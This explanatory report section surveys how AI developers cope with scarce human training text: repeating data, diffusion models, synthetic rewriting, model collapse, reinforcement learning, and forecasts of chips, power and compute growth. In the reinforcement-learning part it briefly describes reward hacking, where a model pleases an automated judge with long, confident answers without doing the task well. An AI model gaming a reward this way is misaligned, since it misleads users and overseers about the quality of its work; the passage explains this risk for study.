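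Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a larger study, *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. They found that a diffusion model trained on 500 million distinct tokens performed about as well as a standard one trained on 1.5 billion. They also trained a diffusion model and a standard model, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs, and the diffusion model overtook the standard one on programming tests. Adding noise during training improved the standard models, but they still performed worse than the diffusion models.

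Much of this advantage seems to come from weak regularization in the standard models. Prabhudesai and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison at that setting, with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens, and diffusion was again clearly ahead, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for the standard model. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 for diffusion and 3.42 for the standard model. The diffusion figures are only upper limits on the loss, so the small remaining difference doesn't show that the standard model is better.

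Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, looked for the source of the advantage by changing one thing at a time. They trained models with 0.6 billion parameters on 3 billion tokens for 120 epochs and tested them on six sets of questions:

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 46.8% |
| Standard, with randomly hidden input tokens | 48.0% |
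| Diffusion | 48.1% |
| Standard, with weight decay of 0.5 | 50.0% |
| Standard, with dropout of 0.1 | 51.3% |

Hiding tokens gave a standard model nearly all the benefit of diffusion. Dropout, which switches off a random share of the network's internal signals at each training step, helped it more. Gao and colleagues got this gain by applying dropout to the layers that process each token separately. They got little from applying it to attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another. Prabhudesai and colleagues had also applied it to attention and seen no improvement.

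Randomly hiding parts of the text may still help when combined with strong weight decay. Xu and colleagues trained standard models on a mix of complete and partly hidden passages, which improved the models about as much as having 1.3 times as much text. Both rebuttals used smaller experiments than Ni and colleagues' experiment with Python code, so diffusion could retain some advantage at that scale.

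For the largest models, computing power is a greater obstacle. Prabhudesai and colleagues give a formula for the compute at which diffusion overtakes standard training, which grows a little faster than the square of the number of distinct tokens. The formula gives about 7×10^31 FLOP for 40 trillion tokens, the amount that Meta used for Llama 4 Scout. That is more than 100,000 times the estimated compute used to train Grok 4. An extrapolation this long can't be accurate, but diffusion still looks much more promising for small collections, such as medical records or text in a rare language, than for the whole web.

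### From millions of tokens to trillions

Most of these experiments used tiny amounts of text by the standards of current models. Compared with Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens, the gap is as follows:

| Study | Large repeated sample | Factor below 40 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 44 billion | 900 |
| Ni and colleagues | 10 billion | 4,000 |
| Gao and colleagues | 3 billion | 13,000 |
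| Kim and colleagues | 1.6 billion | 25,000 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 800 million | 50,000 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | 500 million | 80,000 |
| Xu and colleagues | 400 million | 100,000 |

The claim that repeating text for four epochs is nearly as good as training on new text has the best support, since it comes from the largest samples. Applying the fivefold gain to larger amounts of text requires much more extrapolation. Kim and colleagues found gains of at least fivefold at all four sample sizes, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens, and the curves for their recipes run roughly parallel. They take this as a sign that the gain will persist with more text, but they call the analysis preliminary and the fits noisy.

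Small errors in such curves matter a lot when the curves are extended this far. Kim and colleagues and Xu and colleagues trained models on samples of the same web collection and fitted curves to predict the loss with unlimited text. Kim and colleagues' curves level off at a loss of about 1.9, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of 15%. Xu and colleagues' curve levels off at 0.31, or 73%. Each set of curves fits its own experiments well, so a good fit at a few hundred million tokens is weak evidence of the loss at 40 trillion.

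These models also have far more parameters per token than current large ones. Kim and colleagues' largest model had seven parameters for every distinct token, while a compute-optimal model has one for every twenty. Under Lovelace and colleagues' simplest formula, three repeats would add about 0.48 to the loss of the first model and less than 0.004 to that of the second. Overfitting is therefore a minor problem at the ratios developers use today, and strong weight decay would probably do more harm than good. Strong weight decay becomes useful only when a developer has far more compute than its supply of text would normally require. Lovelace and colleagues give a break-even point for two cases, at roughly 130 and 170 times the compute that 20 tokens per parameter would require.

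### Does lower loss mean more ability?

Test scores mostly agree with the loss, but the tests are easy and the models are weak. Kim and colleagues used three sets of multiple-choice questions on everyday physics and school science, and looked at the scores only after choosing their recipes. Their best ensemble beat the best model without strong regularization by 9% on average. The largest gain Xu and colleagues reported was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where hiding tokens raised the score from 45% to 55%. Guessing gives 50%, so both scores are close to chance.

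Kim and colleagues ran a more useful test with an existing model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, which has about 3 billion parameters. They continued its training on mathematical text, using only 4 billion of the 73 billion tokens available. An ensemble of eight such models averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a single model trained on all 73 billion tokens with the original settings. Kim and colleagues count this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency, but part of the gain came from a simpler change. Adjusting the parameters after smaller batches of text raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5% before any repetition or ensembling, and the model trained on the full set did not have this advantage. Weight decay did not help in this experiment.

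A lower loss also does not always mean better test scores. Ni and colleagues saw some models become better at answering questions while their loss on unseen text was rising. A model trained on the same text many times can become overconfident. It then gives a very low probability to some correct tokens, which raises the average loss sharply, but it may still rank the right answer above the wrong ones. In another comparison by the same group, the models trained on medium-quality text had the lowest loss, but those trained on high-quality text did better on the tests.

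The models in these experiments are still weak in absolute terms. Ni and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 1 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens for 480 epochs, and it scored about 33% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25% and Chinchilla scored 67.6%. Experiments on models this weak can show that a training method helps with simple questions, but not whether it would help a much larger model write a long program or check a proof.

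### What a fivefold gain is worth

If developers double the amount of text they use every year, the estimated 5.17-fold gain in data efficiency covers log 5.17 / log 2 ≈ 2.4 years of growth, and the measured 3.75-fold gain covers 1.9. Kim and colleagues' baseline already repeats its text, so these gains are in addition to the repetition that Villalobos and colleagues allow for in their estimate of the data stock. Adding about two years to their median date would move the point at which demand for text equals supply from 2028 to about 2030.

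That calculation leaves out the compute. Training on 200 million tokens for a single epoch, with 20 tokens per parameter, takes about 1.2×10^16 FLOP. Kim and colleagues' best ensemble has five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and training them for 8 to 16 epochs takes between 7×10^19 and 1.3×10^20 FLOP. That is roughly 6,000 to 11,000 times as much compute for a 3.75-fold gain. Even if the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, an increase of that size would take more than five years.

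Nobody was trying to minimize the compute the method uses, and a developer could get part of the gain with less. But a developer who is short of text will have to use more compute to learn more from the same data, and the supply of chips and electricity will limit how quickly the gain arrives.

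## Generated text and reinforcement learning as substitutes for human text

Developers who run short of human writing can use models to produce more training material. People often use the term "synthetic data" for all of the techniques involved, though they work differently. In rewriting, a model converts a human document into another form, such as a list of questions and answers. In free generation, a model writes new text from a short prompt, perhaps only a topic. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, a model attempts a problem and a program rewards it if the answer is right, so the model needs no text to imitate.

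### Model collapse

The main worry about free generation is that rare things disappear. Suppose a training set has 1,000 passages about plants. Common plants take up 900 of them, and the other 100 passages each describe a different rare plant. A model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new passages, which become the only training data for the next model. The chance that none of them is about a particular rare plant is (1 − 1/1,000)^1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the next model has no trace of the plant and neither it nor any later model will write about it. After more rounds of this, the average number of rare plants left is:

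| Generation | Rare plants remaining |
|---|---|
| Human text | 100 |
| 1 | 63 |
| 2 | 47 |
| 5 | 27 |
| 10 | 16 |

The number of passages about rare plants stays near 100 on average, because some plants get several passages by luck, but the passages cover fewer and fewer plants. A common plant that starts with 100 passages will almost certainly still appear in the text after all ten generations.

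Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. Models first lose rare cases, and later their output has little variety and little resemblance to the original data. Sampling alone can cause this, as in the plant example, and real models add further errors because they are limited in size and imperfectly trained.

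Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect of training on generated text using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles, used it to write a continuation for every block of 64 tokens, fine-tuned the next model on these continuations, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original articles, later models predicted real Wikipedia text noticeably worse. These models also produced some passages that the first model would almost never have written, a sign that errors were building up. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the decline was minor.

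In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that the usual experiment is unrealistic because it discards the earlier data at each generation, whereas human text remains available after models generate more. They trained sequences of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a set of simple children's stories, and each model wrote a new set of the same size. The loss rose with every generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when the team added them to all the earlier stories. The larger amount of data did not explain the difference, since models trained on equally large sets of purely generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

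They also proved a version of this for linear regression, where a model fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If each generation replaces the data, the error after n generations is n times the error of the first model. If the data accumulate, the error is the first model's multiplied by

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After ten generations, the error has grown tenfold with replacement and by 55% with accumulation. The n-th batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise matters less and less.

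This is a good reply to the claim that generated text must ruin future models, but it doesn't show that such text is useful. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error of image models still rose slowly with accumulation, and that generated faces lost details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in their text experiment, so it used no human text. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained on accumulated generated data can end up worse than one trained on the real data alone. Regularly adding new real data also prevents collapse, according to work reviewed in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), but a developer facing a shortage lacks new human text to add.

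### How much rewritten text to use

Collapse experiments mostly use generated text indiscriminately. Developers who use it on purpose can base it on human documents and choose how much to mix in. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of human and generated text. The generated text came from a model with 7 billion parameters, which rewrote web pages in clear, encyclopedic English, rewrote them as questions and answers, or wrote new textbook chapters.

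Kang and colleagues found that rewritten text worked best as about 30% of the training mixture. On large datasets, training on one third rewritten text and two thirds web pages reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than training on web pages alone, while rewritten text alone was no faster. Freely generated textbooks did much worse on their own, and their best share was often below 5% for small models and datasets. The speed-up probably overstates the benefit of rewriting, because the researchers compared the mixture with unfiltered web pages, which a developer could also improve by filtering, and did not count the compute used for rewriting.

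The form of the rewritten text matters more than the size of the model that writes it. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on equal parts original and rewritten text, then averaged their scores on 12 tests:

| Training data | Average score, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| DCLM, the best web collection tested | 13.8 |
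| Rewritten in the style of Wikipedia | 13.1 |
| Rewritten as tutorials | 14.3 |
| Rewritten as questions and answers (FAQ) | 14.5 |
| Rewritten as tables with a question | 14.8 |
| Rewritten as mathematical word problems | 15.3 |

A rewriter with 1 billion parameters produced the word problems in the last row. Using a 27-billion-parameter rewriter instead lowered the score to 14.8, so rewriting takes fairly little computing power. Some of the gain may come from practice with the test format, since the tests include mathematical word problems and questions about tables.

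Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, included the cost of rewriting in the compute budget:

C = 6ND + 4N′RD

The first term is the usual training compute. In the second, N′ is the number of parameters in the rewriter and R is the share of rewritten tokens. The rewriter uses about 2N′ FLOP to read each source token and another 2N′ to write each new one. The researchers fitted a scaling law to small runs and predicted that the best share for general text would rise from under 10% at 3×10^18 FLOP to 32% at 10^22. They then trained a model with 22 billion parameters using 10^22 FLOP, and its error was within 1.1% of the prediction. Of the four shares they tried at that scale, 32% was the best. The rewriter had only 1.7 billion parameters, so rewriting added less than 2% to the training compute.

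The results for different kinds of text show where the benefit came from. They are in bits per byte, a form of the loss that allows comparison between models that split text into different tokens. Lower is better:

| Test text | Human text only | 32% rewritten | The rewriter itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.726 | 0.716 | 0.758 |
| C4, ordinary web pages | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.844 |
| 100 programming languages | 1.106 | 0.694 | 0.511 |
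| Average of 16 sources | 1.061 | 0.983 | 0.972 |

The new model beat its rewriter on 10 of the 16 sources with about a tenth of the rewriter's training compute, so the rewriter's ability does not strictly limit the new model's. But rewriting hardly helped with Wikipedia and ordinary web pages. A third of the average improvement came from programming languages, which the rewriter's training data covered in much more detail than the new model's web text. There, rewriting passed on what the rewriter had learned from human-written code. This is useful to a small developer, but less useful to a developer whose model has already been trained on everything the rewriter has.

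### Rewriting when human text is scarce

Roberts and colleagues also tested a case closer to that of the largest developers. They limited the human text to 5 billion tokens and trained each rewriter, which was the same size as the final model, on that text alone. A stronger model then rewrote 1,000 documents as examples to teach the rewriters the task. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the best model trained on a mixture that included rewritten text beat the best model trained only on repeated human text.

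The best share of rewritten text rose with the available compute. For the model with 3 billion parameters, it was 13% with enough compute for three epochs and 71% with enough for 24. By the compute formula, the latter run went through the human text nearly five times and added about 58 billion rewritten tokens. The models trained only on human text began to overfit after about three epochs, much sooner than the strongly regularized models in earlier experiments, so a better baseline might narrow the gap. Rewriting also helped less when the original text came from a different web collection.

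In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured the gain against a strongly regularized baseline. They reused the 200 million tokens from their 2025 study and had Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained on far more text, rewrite every document up to 32 times. The loss of a model with 300 million parameters fell from 3.55 to 3.41, as much as it would have with 1.48 times as much human text. The gain had almost stopped growing by 32 rewrites. The 32 versions total about 3.7 billion tokens, so it took nearly 40 rewritten tokens to replace one new human token.

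Joining all versions of a document into one long "megadocument" raised the gain to 1.64 times the human text. Inserting short generated explanations of how each part of the original document leads to the next raised it to 1.80 times, with less sign of levelling off. If developers double their text every year, a factor of 1.8 covers about ten months of growth. Kim and colleagues found that these gains add to those from ensembles, so the total could be larger.

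Researchers still disagree about how far rewriting can expand a dataset. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fits a formula in which each method of expanding a dataset is worth at most a certain amount of new text. It projects that paraphrasing stops helping models above 7 billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues object that paraphrasing helped their model with 22 billion, but that model had plenty of human text and a rewriter with outside knowledge. The largest model they trained under a real shortage had 3 billion parameters, so their objection doesn't settle what would happen to a large model that has run out of text.

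Rewriting can also recover pages that developers would otherwise discard. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a model whose developers rewrote Korean web pages that their filters had rejected and kept the rewritten versions that passed. Such recovery may matter most in languages with little good text, though *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) notes that most studies of rewriting have used English.

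### Where reinforcement learning gets its information

For reinforcement learning, developers collect problems with known answers and have the model write several attempts at each. A program called a verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes the tokens in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable.

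The model writes all the attempts itself, so the new information comes from the verifier. If one attempt in eight is correct, the verifier identifies it, and training makes the model more likely to work that way. When the task takes place in an environment, such as a computer on which the model can run programs, the environment also provides information, including error messages and test results.

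A verdict of right or wrong contains very little information. If the model succeeds with probability p, the verdict is worth on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when p is one half and about 0.01 bits when p is one in a thousand. A single token of human text with a loss of 2 contains about 2.9 bits, while an attempt may be thousands of tokens long. Much of the information in human text is unpredictable wording that teaches the model nothing, whereas a verdict is about exactly what the developer wants to improve. Even so, reinforcement learning needs a lot of computation for each bit it gains.

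Reinforcement learning depends on the model succeeding sometimes. As *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains, a model receives no reward for a solution that it never produces. With a success rate of one in a thousand, sixteen attempts at a problem have only a 1.6% chance of including a correct one. Pretraining on human text makes early successes likely enough for reinforcement learning to start.

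Mathematics and programming suit this method because a program can check a numerical answer or run code against tests millions of times at little cost. A legal argument or a short story has no such test. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) notes that methods based on verifiable rewards are hard to extend to open-ended tasks. Developers can train another model to judge the answers, but *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) warns that this is prone to reward hacking, in which a model gets high rewards without doing the task well. For example, it might learn to write long, confident answers because the judge gives them higher scores.

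Freely generated data is also safer to use when it can be checked reliably. *The AI revolution is running out of data*, a December 2024 Nature feature by Nicola Jones, gives the example of AlphaGeometry, which learned to solve geometry problems from 100 million synthetic examples and no human demonstrations.

### Returns to more reinforcement learning

Pretraining has well-tested scaling laws, but reinforcement learning had few until recently. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. At an H100's peak speed, that would be about 1.4×10^24 FLOP, or 0.3% of the estimate for Grok 4. Performance followed a sigmoid, a curve that rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens towards a ceiling. On one such curve with a ceiling of 60%, a model that has reached 30% would gain 10 percentage points from the first doubling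 of compute, 8 from the second and 5 from the third.

Training methods differed in the highest performance they could reach, while many technical details affected only how quickly a model approached that limit. For stable methods, results early in a run predicted later results well. Larger models also had higher limits. A developer whose model has stopped improving may therefore gain more from a larger model or a better method than from a longer run, but a larger model renews the need for pretraining data.

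Researchers can use games to study reinforcement learning without any human text. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) trained agents in Starpilot and Craftax, two games that generate new levels automatically. Scaling laws fitted to small runs predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times more compute. But in Craftax, the best model size did not always grow with compute. Both games also provide endless practice and exact scores, which most useful work does not.

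### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the evidence comes from a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on several sets of mathematics problems. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds.

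An invented example shows how this can happen. Before training, a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 2%. After training, it solves A in 90% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 200 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

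*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) replies that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses, because a model given hundreds of attempts can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The study proposes counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct, and argues that reinforcement learning does improve reasoning by this measure.

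*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* offers another argument that training can produce new abilities. It argues that training makes a model more reliable at small steps it could already do sometimes, and that the model can then combine these steps into solutions it could not produce before. If a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each right 70% of the time, it solves the whole problem in fewer than one attempt in a thousand. At 97% per step, it succeeds more than half the time. One could call this a sharpened skill or a new ability, and the difference hardly matters to a user.

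A model can go well beyond its examples by combining steps it knows, but it cannot learn facts this way if they are in neither its training text nor its environment. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites recent evidence that reinforcement learning works less by adding knowledge than by activating abilities the model already has. On that view, reinforcement learning can replace many worked solutions but not the earlier training on a broad range of text.

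### Paid experts and deployed use

Developers can also pay people for new material. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nature that the company's sources include "data from AI trainers", along with public, licensed and synthetic data. Experts can write only a tiny amount of text compared with what pretraining uses. If 10,000 experts each wrote 1,000 problems of 1,000 tokens, they would produce 10 billion tokens, one four-thousandth of Llama 4 Scout's training set. But if a model attempted each of those problems 16 times during reinforcement learning, at 10,000 tokens per attempt, it would generate 1.6 trillion tokens of practice.

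People who use AI products supply another kind of data, including requests that show what they need and corrections that show where a model failed. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interaction to become more valuable as machine-written text spreads online. Companies differ in which user data they train on. According to Nature, Meta trains on audio and images from its virtual-reality headsets and the transcription service Otter uses recordings with identifying details removed, while Zoom's terms rule out training on customers' content. User feedback is a weaker check than automatic testing by a program, because people may approve a wrong answer.

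### What each substitute can replace

If a developer wants a model to learn about a new medicine that appears in only one published report, rewriting the report in thirty ways may help and can replace some repeated training on the original. The rewrites cannot add a side effect that the report omits. A model that writes freely about the medicine can pass on related pharmacology from its own training, but anything it writes about this drug may be a guess.

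Reinforcement learning can teach a model to calculate drug doses without human-written solutions, because a program can check the arithmetic. It can't teach the model how patients respond to a drug unless the training environment includes a laboratory, a clinical trial or an accurate simulation. Doctors can write down unpublished cases, and users' questions can reveal the model's mistakes, but neither source can supply trillions of tokens on every other subject.

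## Forecasts of chips, power, money and training time

Repeating text, rewriting it and replacing it with reinforcement learning all take extra computing power, so a shortage of human writing makes developers depend more on the supply of chips. That supply is growing quickly, but the largest training runs have been growing faster.

### Four growth rates

People who ask whether compute growth is slowing may have any of four quantities in mind. Epoch AI has estimated all of them:

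| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest language-model training runs | 5-fold | since 2020 |
| Compute that OpenAI uses for all purposes | 4-fold | 2024 and 2025 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5-fold | since 2024 |
| Computing power of all the world's AI chips | 3-fold | 2025 |

Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of four to six for the rate for training runs, but there is little data on closed models after early 2025.

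OpenAI's growth is the best documented of any developer's because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it rents. This was 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. It also estimates that at the end of 2025 Google DeepMind had 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and xAI, now part of SpaceX, about 600,000. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of findings, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold.

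Chip sales grew much faster in 2023, roughly sixfold, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing since 2024. These signs are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

Growth in the world's total computing capacity follows growth in chip sales with a delay. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, about 13 million of them that year. If annual sales grow 2.5-fold, 2026 sales will add 33 million and bring the total to 53 million, a 2.7-fold increase. Another year of the same sales growth would bring it to about 137 million, a 2.6-fold increase. Epoch AI had earlier calculated growth in capacity of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, but in November 2026 it estimated that capacity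 was already growing 2.6-fold a year.

All these figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains that an H100-equivalent compares chips by peak 8-bit operations per second, a speed that real work seldom reaches. Most of the estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. They also count chips on delivery, and installation can take months.

### Running for longer

The compute used in a training run depends on how many AI chips exist, what share of them the developer has, what share of those it uses for the run, and how long the run lasts. The growth rates of these factors multiply. If the world's total triples, the developer's share grows by a third, and runs become 1.4 times as long, then compute grows 3 × 1.33 × 1.4 = 5.6-fold. This is close to the observed rate, even though chip sales grow only half as fast.

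Epoch AI found the 1.4-fold lengthening in a sample of 38 large language models released since 2020. It won't continue indefinitely, because a long run commits the developer to old methods and old chips. A developer who starts later has less time to train but can use better ones. For runs that all finish on the same day, a simple formula describes the trade-off:

value of the run = d × e^(−gd)

Here d is the length of the run in years and g is the combined rate at which algorithms and chips improve. The value is highest when d = 1/g. Epoch AI's median estimates are that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing power for the same price. These estimates give g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4. The best length is therefore 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's median result. By this formula, an 18-month run achieves 30% less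 than an 8.6-month run and only slightly more than a 3-month run.

The estimated limit on the length of a training run has an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months, largely because estimates of algorithmic progress range from twofold to sixfold a year, and faster progress makes long runs less attractive. On current trends, training runs will reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If nothing else changed, compute growth would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

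Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. More recently, run length has grown 1.4-fold a year and training compute fivefold, which puts the share closer to a fifth. If runs stopped getting longer, developers could compensate by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters.

### Using more of a developer's chips

Developers use most of their chips for work other than final training runs, so they could do a much larger run with the chips they already have. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, and in 2024 most of its research compute went to experiments. At 30% of peak speed, all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have done 5×10^26 FLOP, the estimated training compute of Grok 4, in 11 days. In 8.6 months they could have done 1.2×10^28 FLOP, or 24 times as much,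 which is about two years of growth at fivefold a year.

OpenAI would have had to shut down ChatGPT and cancel its experiments to do this. If it used only the half of its computing power that goes to research, the training run could be 12 times as large as Grok 4's, an increase equal to a year and a half of growth.

Training runs compete with paying customers for chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises a model by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla in which the number of tokens that the world's chips can generate grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand appears to grow about tenfold. Rental prices for AI chips rose by around 30% in 2026. Better memory and faster connections between chips help somewhat, because they let a system serve more users with the same computing power. Epoch AI estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold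 for computing power. But a developer that can sell every token it generates has a strong reason not to give more chips to a single training run.

### Using more of the world's chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated the leading developers' share of the world's AI computing power. That share depends on how many chips were running at the end of 2025, and so on how long installation takes. If it takes three months, the total was about 16 million H100-equivalents. The five largest developers had 38% of that, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 18% by Epoch AI's later estimates. If installation takes six months, the total was 12 million, and the five largest developers had about half.

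The rest of the chips run recommendation systems, smaller companies' models, open models and AI for images, biology and other fields. Five hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, owned 71% of the hardware in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A developer can therefore increase its share of the chips by renting from them or from a rival, as Anthropic did when it agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips.

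To show how long this can last, Epoch AI imagines two developers that together hold 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so it doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% within five. If the world's total instead grows at the more recent rate of 2.6-fold, they reach 80% in little more than three years:

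| Years from the start | Share if the world's total grows 3-fold | Share if it grows 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 3 | 47% | 73% |
| 4 | 63% | impossible |
| 5 | 84% | impossible |

The developers' growth would have to slow before then, or the whole industry's would have to speed up. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold growth beyond that point would require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, even with chips getting cheaper. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, around 7 or 8% of the world's present output. Epoch AI considers this possible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth.

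### Lead times

A second reason to expect a slowdown is the time it takes to build. In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They prefer to expand in steps and look at the results of each before paying for the next. But every step is a larger project than the last and takes longer to finish:

| Main constraint | A developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
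|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

A cloud provider may supply a thousand chips within days. A chipmaker expanding an existing factory waits 12 to 18 months for new machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, and then needs time to install them and reduce the number of defective chips. A new factory takes about three years to build, plus any time spent on permits.

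Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this stock was growing 2.2-fold a year. If that trend continued, the stock would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035.

Fewer than two tenfold increases cause a delay of five years because the delays accumulate. Growing from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes a little over five rounds of 2.2-fold growth. If a tenfold increase adds a year, a 2.2-fold increase adds about 0.34 years, so the first round takes 0.34 years longer than before, the second 0.68 years longer, and so on. The five delays total 0.34 × (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) ≈ 5 years.

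The result depends heavily on the assumption of one year per tenfold increase. Epoch AI says the true figure may be only four months, which would cut the total delay to 1.7 years. It also lists several ways the argument could fail. Investors might not have to wait for a finished product if better benchmarks, or scaling laws for economic value, could predict returns earlier. Builders can work faster, as xAI did when it completed the first Colossus in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money. A government could pay for a crash programme, and robots might eventually speed up construction. Epoch AI still expects a slowdown, and says it may have missed some bottlenecks, such as the time needed to train construction workers.

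### What companies built in 2026

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing 3.3-fold a year. This is close to Nesov's estimate of 3.55-fold a year for the largest training systems.

| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | xAI, Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 300,000 |
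| December 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta, Prometheus | 760,000 |
| July 2026 (as planned in June) | xAI, Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| October 2027 (planned) | Google, Goodnight | 2.0 million |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta, Hyperion | 3.7 million |

Hyperion is a good test of the lead-time argument because Epoch AI cited it in 2025 as an example of a slow project, expected to be finished in late 2029 or 2030. Under the 2026 schedule, it becomes the world's largest site in January 2028. Either construction is going faster than Epoch AI expected or the new date is for an early phase, but in both cases much of the computing power arrives sooner.

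The schedule is also weak evidence that growth is slowing. At the old pace, the record would reach about 5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, a third more than Hyperion is due to have. But plans can change, and some projects may be missing from the list. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that its database covered 44% of global AI compute in September 2026.

Spending has not followed the lead-time forecast either. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. But one year can't refute the forecast, because the delay it predicts at this scale is only a few months, and most of the sites that opened in 2026 were already under way when the forecast was published.

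In November 2025, when Anthropic had less than $9 billion in annualized revenue, it announced a $50 billion building programme. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the programme. Lenders arranged much of this debt before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026, without waiting to see what the previous generation of data centres would earn.

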